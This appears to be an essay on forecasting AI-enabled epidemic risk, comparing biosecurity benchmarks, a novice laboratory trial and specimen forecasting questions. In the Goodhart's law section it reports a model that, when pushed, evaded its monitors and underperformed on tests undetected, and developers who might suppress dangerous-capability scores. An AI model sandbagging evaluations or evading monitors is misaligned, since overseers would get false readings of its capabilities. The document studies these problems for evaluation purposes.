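A good reason to lower an estimate is a fact that the expert didn't have and would have accepted beforehand as relevant. Suppose an expert assumed that virologists score about 80% on the VCT, then learned that the average is 22%. Matching the best team would mean less than the expert had thought, so a lower estimate would be fair. The expert should have been equally ready to raise the estimate if the test had proved harder than expected. The Active Site trial is also a good reason, since it measured something much closer to the danger. But it can justify only the later fall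 from 0.3% to 0.2%, because when the second panel first said 0.3%, its members still believed that AI would more than double novices' success.

The absence of an epidemic since April 2025 is a bad reason to doubt the forecast, which was for 2028. Even if 2028 passes without an epidemic, that would prove very little.

It is also a bad sign if someone dismisses a test once a model has passed it and names a harder one without saying what passing that would mean. The second panel is partly protected against this charge because its members said in advance that a trial in which a quarter of novices succeed would raise the risk to 0.7%. If Active Site gets that result and the panel's median stays at 0.2%, the members will need to explain why.

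Parry and colleagues also looked separately at the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median risk estimate was 0.18% before the result and 0.10% after it. Their accuracy on the trial is little reason to trust their epidemic forecasts more than other people's, because in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks.

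### Asking the original panel again

In July 2025 TIME reported that the Forecasting Research Institute planned to survey the same experts again, to see whether their estimates had risen as they said they would. A repeat survey would remove the biggest weakness in the comparison above, because researchers could compare each expert's new forecast with their earlier ones.

Suppose an expert originally put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if a model matched the top team. A forecast of about 1.5% now would be consistent with that earlier answer. If the expert still says 0.3%, the institute can ask why. It should first ask whether they accept that o3 met the milestone, since someone who thinks a tie doesn't count has no reason to change their forecast. It should also ask about the same event and year as before, which means asking before 2028 begins.

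Since the first survey, AI has advanced faster than most people expected and open-weight models have improved, which would tend to raise estimates of risk. The reassuring laboratory trial and the safeguards companies have added would tend to lower them. A median of 0.6% could therefore mean that the VCT result had a modest effect, or that it had a large effect which the trial then mostly reversed. The institute could separate some of these effects by telling a randomly chosen half of the panel how virologists score on the test and how strict the marking is. If that half gave lower estimates, the forecasters who produced the original 1.5% probably misunderstood the milestone.

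The result would also depend on who returned. Parry and colleagues got 65 of their 77 forecasters back after three months, but the original experts would be returning after well over a year, to a survey that once took up to 15 hours. If mainly the most worried came back, the median could rise even though nobody had changed their mind. Comparing each person's new forecast only with their own earlier one would avoid this, but it would leave out those who had not returned.

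A rise to 1.5% would show that the experts are consistent, which matters to anyone who wants to use conditional forecasts as an early warning. It would not show that the risk is 1.5%, because the experts' original conditional forecasts could have been wrong. A panel that departed from its own conditional forecasts could be closer to the truth.

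## What to measure once models outscore the experts

By April 2026, two AI models had outscored every virologist who had taken the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Beating the experts therefore no longer distinguishes new models from each other, but their scores on the test still do. In December SecureBio reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored about 61%, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra and 17 more than o3 in April 2025.

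### Room above the experts

Comparing models with experts on the VCT no longer separates better models from worse ones, but the score still can, because the best model gets about 39% of the questions wrong.

Those remaining mistakes could matter. If a project runs into four problems as hard as VCT questions and fails unless the advice on all four is completely right, it would succeed 14% of the time with a model that scores 61% and 66% of the time with one that scores 90%, though both models are better than any expert on the test. Real projects must tolerate more mistakes than this, since a virologist who scores 22% would succeed only about once in 400 attempts.

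A test can also stop measuring improvement before any model reaches 100%, because its answer key may contain mistakes. If the VCT's key were wrong on a tenth of the questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 90%, and a higher score would mean the model had learned the key's mistakes.

Models with high scores in other areas also have plenty of room for improvement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its general capability index.

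Evaluators can keep tracking progress after models saturate a test. SecureBio points out that they can link the old test to its successor by running some of the same models on both. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, which SecureBio designed to be harder to pass by taking shortcuts.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for a particular result. A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities can oblige a developer to add costly safeguards or delay a release, so the developer benefits from a low score. SecureBio warns that a company could hold its score down while the model's underlying ability keeps growing. The company could do this without outright cheating if it stopped looking for better prompts once the score looked safe.

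Developers want high scores on science tests because they attract customers. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, introduces 750 tasks for judging whether models can handle realistic life sciences research. Most of the researchers work at OpenAI, which sells models to biologists. A developer with this incentive is tempted to train a model on similar tasks until it does better on the test than in a laboratory.

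Science tests and danger tests draw on many of the same skills, so comparing them provides a rough check. A model that improves sharply on science tests but not on danger tests deserves a closer look. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the score on OpenAI's own test of routine laboratory work rose by 23 points, according to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), while SecureBio's VCT result rose by about four. The tests measure different things, and OpenAI's own VCT results were higher than SecureBio's, so this gap is not evidence that OpenAI held anything back. Learning what a normal gap looks like will take several more generations of models.

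The model can also distort the result without the developer's help. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. So even an honest developer might report a score that is too low.

### What the newer tests measure

| Test | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Answer questions about laboratory work with especially worrying pathogens | GPT-5.5: 64.7%; experts: 31% |
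| World Class Biology | Answer 96 open questions that only a handful of experts could answer | GPT-5.5: 53.2% |
| ABC-Bench | Write code for designing DNA and running a laboratory robot, among other tasks | Full marks on two of three tasks; experts: 20% to 33% |
| ABLE | Use specialised biological AI tools in nine protein-design tasks | Too many refusals from GPT-5.5 for a clear result |
| BioBasicsBench | Interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks | GPT-6 Astra: 66.7% |
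| LabBench | Decide what a laboratory should do next, given its records | GPT-6 Astra: 40.8% |
| Active Site's trial | Help novices complete three laboratory tasks | 5.2% succeeded with AI, 6.6% without |

SecureBio's pathogen test is more closely related to biological risk than the VCT, but it is no harder, since both GPT-5.5 and the human experts scored higher on it. World Class Biology is harder for people, but newer models don't reliably do better on it. SecureBio measured GPT-5.2 Pro at 63.2%, ten points above the later GPT-5.5, though the older model refused about 16% of the questions. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored lower than GPT-6 Astra. Forecasters could easily misjudge the date of a milestone on such a test, because the date might depend on a quirk of one model.

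Both tests are cheap to rerun, but SecureBio keeps the questions private, so anyone who uses the tests to settle a forecast has to trust SecureBio about their quality.

Agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, are more like real work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks that combine biology and programming. Two models got full marks on the robot task in all ten runs. Another got full marks for designing DNA, although it refused more than half of the attempts. The third task involves screening DNA orders, and the researchers withheld its instructions. Three models refused it every time, and a fourth nearly always did. The other four scored 39% to 78%, compared with an average of 22% for experts.

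The human baseline cost only about $7,000, at $200 for each of the 34 results the researchers used. But the experts had to write Python code, whereas biologists would normally design DNA with a purpose-built tool, and some experts lost marks for programming errors. A model can therefore outscore them partly by being better at programming.

The researchers also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions for a robot, a person passed on any error messages, and the robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. This is limited evidence of reliability, since a system that works only half the time would succeed in all three attempts one time in eight. Still, the result contrasts strikingly with Active Site's trial, in which only 16% of novices with models of the same generation assembled their DNA. The novices needed manual skill and had to choose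 the right pieces of DNA, whereas the robot used a commercial kit that included them.

SecureBio assessed GPT-6.2 Astra with two newer agent tests. In one, the model has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers about it. A version of the model without safeguards scored between 78% and 107%, depending on the tool, where 100% presumably means matching the original. A test like this is slower to saturate because a model can always do better than the original.

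OpenAI and Gamow Labs, a company that makes biological tasks for AI, have instead tried to capture how messy ordinary laboratory work is. In one BioBasicsBench task, GPT-6 Astra had to count bacterial colonies on a plate. It missed some colonies, counted empty spots as colonies, and overcounted by about 12% overall. A novice relying on the model might not catch these mistakes.

LabBench leaves the most room for improvement. Reilly and colleagues marked five AI agents on 406 criteria, and all five failed the same 182, including all 13 about which experiment should come first. But the scores could rise quickly. On one drug-response task, one sentence of advice raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 4 out of 20 to 15, so a better standard prompt might produce much of the improvement that would otherwise require a better model. Gamow Labs offers to produce more such tasks for partners, so it has a commercial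 interest in a test that the best models fail.

Tests in automated laboratories could eventually provide a middle option between written tests and trials with people. DeepTech describes AI Scientists' Last Exam, in which seven models ran 4,079 harmless chemistry experiments on real equipment, using about 777 hours of machine time. GPT-5.5 scored 91 out of 100 at improving recipes in simulation but 16 on the real machines. These tests can be repeated for each new model, but they don't involve novices.

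A reader of SecureBio's essay on evidence suggested a test that would still include human participants. They would write a laboratory plan with or without AI, and a trusted scientist would then try it out. This would show whether participants could get good advice from the model, and it would cost much less than training and supervising them in a laboratory for eight weeks.

### How hard should a danger test be?

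Luca Righetti argued for much harder tests before most of these existed, in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Righetti describes a pattern in which sceptics can dismiss each result in turn. If a model passes a test of biological facts, they can reply that anyone could look those up. If it passes a test that a web search can't solve, they can say that laboratory work depends on troubleshooting. If it can troubleshoot, they can say that a novice wouldn't know what to ask. In this pattern, developers keep making the tests slightly harder, and no result ever justifies an expensive response.

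Righetti feared that by 2025 or 2026 models would match experts on every existing danger test while many decision-makers still found the evidence too weak. This has largely happened on SecureBio's question sets. The proposed remedy is to start with a test that everyone agrees would be convincing and work backwards. In Righetti's version, non-experts would get $50,000, three months and a space like a garage laboratory to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have AI mentors. Unlike Active Site's participants, both groups would have to get the equipment themselves.

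Such a test would be slow and expensive. SecureBio expects researchers to repeat large trials perhaps once a year, while new models come out every few months. A trial with novices would also do little to persuade an official who mainly fears trained biologists.

The more serious objection is that the warning may come too late. If passing a test proves that a model is dangerous, the model was already dangerous before anyone ran the test. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, but the paper didn't come out until 2026. If the trial had found a large benefit, an open-weight model might have been about as capable as the ones tested by then.

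Righetti is right that people should agree in advance on what a result means, but they can do that without making every test extremely hard. A hard test without an agreed threshold has the same problem as an easy one. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI on a new simulation of several weeks of laboratory work. OpenAI does not yet have even a rough threshold for a worrying result on it.

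It makes more sense to use the tests for different purposes. A cheap test can justify temporary precautions and show when a trial is needed, and the trial can then inform decisions about costlier measures. Forecasting questions can follow the same sequence.

### Three linked questions

The questions below are a specimen. The first two are about AI, and forecasters would answer them before anyone knew either result.

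| | Test score | Trial with novices |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will a model average at least 75% on VCT-v2? | Will AI raise the share of novices who complete Active Site's three core tasks by at least 10 percentage points? |
| Human comparison | A fixed score, with the virologists' 22% on the original VCT for reference | Novices with the internet but no AI, at least 160 people per group |
| Model access | Open to the public by the deadline | Open to the public, and within five points of the best VCT-v2 score, when the trial starts |
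| Conditions | All questions, highest effort setting, ten runs, no web search, biological filters off | Eight weeks, biological filters off, AI search summaries blocked for the comparison group |
| Refusals | Left out, but a model that refuses over a quarter of the test doesn't count | Participants stay in the results even if the model refuses to help them |
| Resolver | SecureBio's public dashboard | The Forecasting Research Institute, using the published results |
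| Deadline | Score published by December 31, 2027 | Results published by December 31, 2028 |

A threshold of 65% would be about four points above the newest score, so forecasters would learn little from a "yes". At the average pace since April 2025, the best score would reach about 73% by the end of 2027, so whether a model would reach 75% by then is uncertain. A separate version could count only open-weight models. SecureBio's dashboard already has more than three years of results from nine companies. The question would be void if SecureBio stopped running the test.

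The ten-percentage-point rise in the trial matches Righetti's threshold for bioterrorism risk, but the trial uses easier tasks. With 160 people per group and a success rate near 6.6% without AI, chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. If AI raised the success rate by 15 points, the question would resolve "yes" about nine times in ten. The trial would need about twice as many people as Active Site's first trial and might cost around $4 million.

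Funders should commit the money for a trial before the forecasting starts. If they waited for a high VCT score, the existence of a trial would itself be a sign of fast progress, and the forecasts would be harder to interpret. If no trial produced results in time, that question would resolve as void rather than "no".

The third question is about the risk itself. What is the chance that a human-caused epidemic starting in 2029 kills more than 100,000 people? Accidents and attacks would both count. A panel of epidemiologists and investigators, chosen in advance, would decide the answer by the end of 2032, and would treat an epidemic as human-caused if they judged that "highly likely".

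The forecasters could be 40 biosecurity experts and 40 superforecasters. The organisers would show them sample questions, current scores and the marking rules, because the 2025 panel lacked the scores and may have misunderstood the test. Each forecaster would fill in a table like this one, which uses invented numbers.

| 75% on VCT-v2? | Ten-point gain in the trial? | Chance of both answers | Risk of the epidemic in 2029 |
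|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15% | 1.2% |
| Yes | No | 35% | 0.3% |
| No | Yes | 5% | 1.0% |
| No | No | 45% | 0.2% |

Averaging the risks, weighted by how likely each case is, gives an overall risk of just over 0.4%. The same numbers imply a risk of 0.57% if a model reaches the test score and 0.28% if none does. The risk is 1.15% if the trial finds the ten-point gain and 0.24% if it doesn't, so this forecaster would learn much more from the trial than from the test.

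Forecasters would also write down why each result mattered to them, and the organisers would ask for a new estimate after each result came in. Anyone whose new estimate differed from the one in their table would have to explain what else had changed.

### The same questions in 2025

Suppose forecasters had answered a similar set of questions in January 2025, including whether a model would score at least 40% on the VCT by the end of that year. The best score at the time was 33.6%. Justen later found that the top score on the text-only questions had more than quadrupled between late 2022 and April 2025. A panel that knew this history would probably have given the milestone a good chance. OpenAI's o3 reached the milestone in April, scoring 43.8%.

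The trial would have surprised them in the other direction. The median forecasts for Active Site's two groups were 15 points apart, so many of the panel would presumably have predicted a gain of at least ten points. Instead, the AI group did slightly worse. The trial had only half the participants that the specimen requires, but the result was so far below a ten-point gain that the answer would clearly have been "no". The trial would also have missed a deadline at the end of 2025, which is why the specimen allows an extra year for it.

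With the invented numbers above, the forecaster's estimate would have risen from just over 0.4% to 0.57% after o3's result, then fallen to 0.3% after the trial. The real 2025 survey covered the virology test and novices' success in the laboratory as separate scenarios, so it has no published forecast for what happened, which was that a model matched the best virologists on paper and then novices in a trial got no clear benefit.

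The first answer depended on the threshold. At 22%, the question would have been pointless, because *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* reports that even GPT-4o, a 2024 model, matched the median virologist. At 55%, the answer would have been "no", unless xAI's 61% on the text-only questions counted. But that "no" would have left the forecaster in the example at 0.2% instead of 0.3%, a small difference compared with the one a successful trial would have made.
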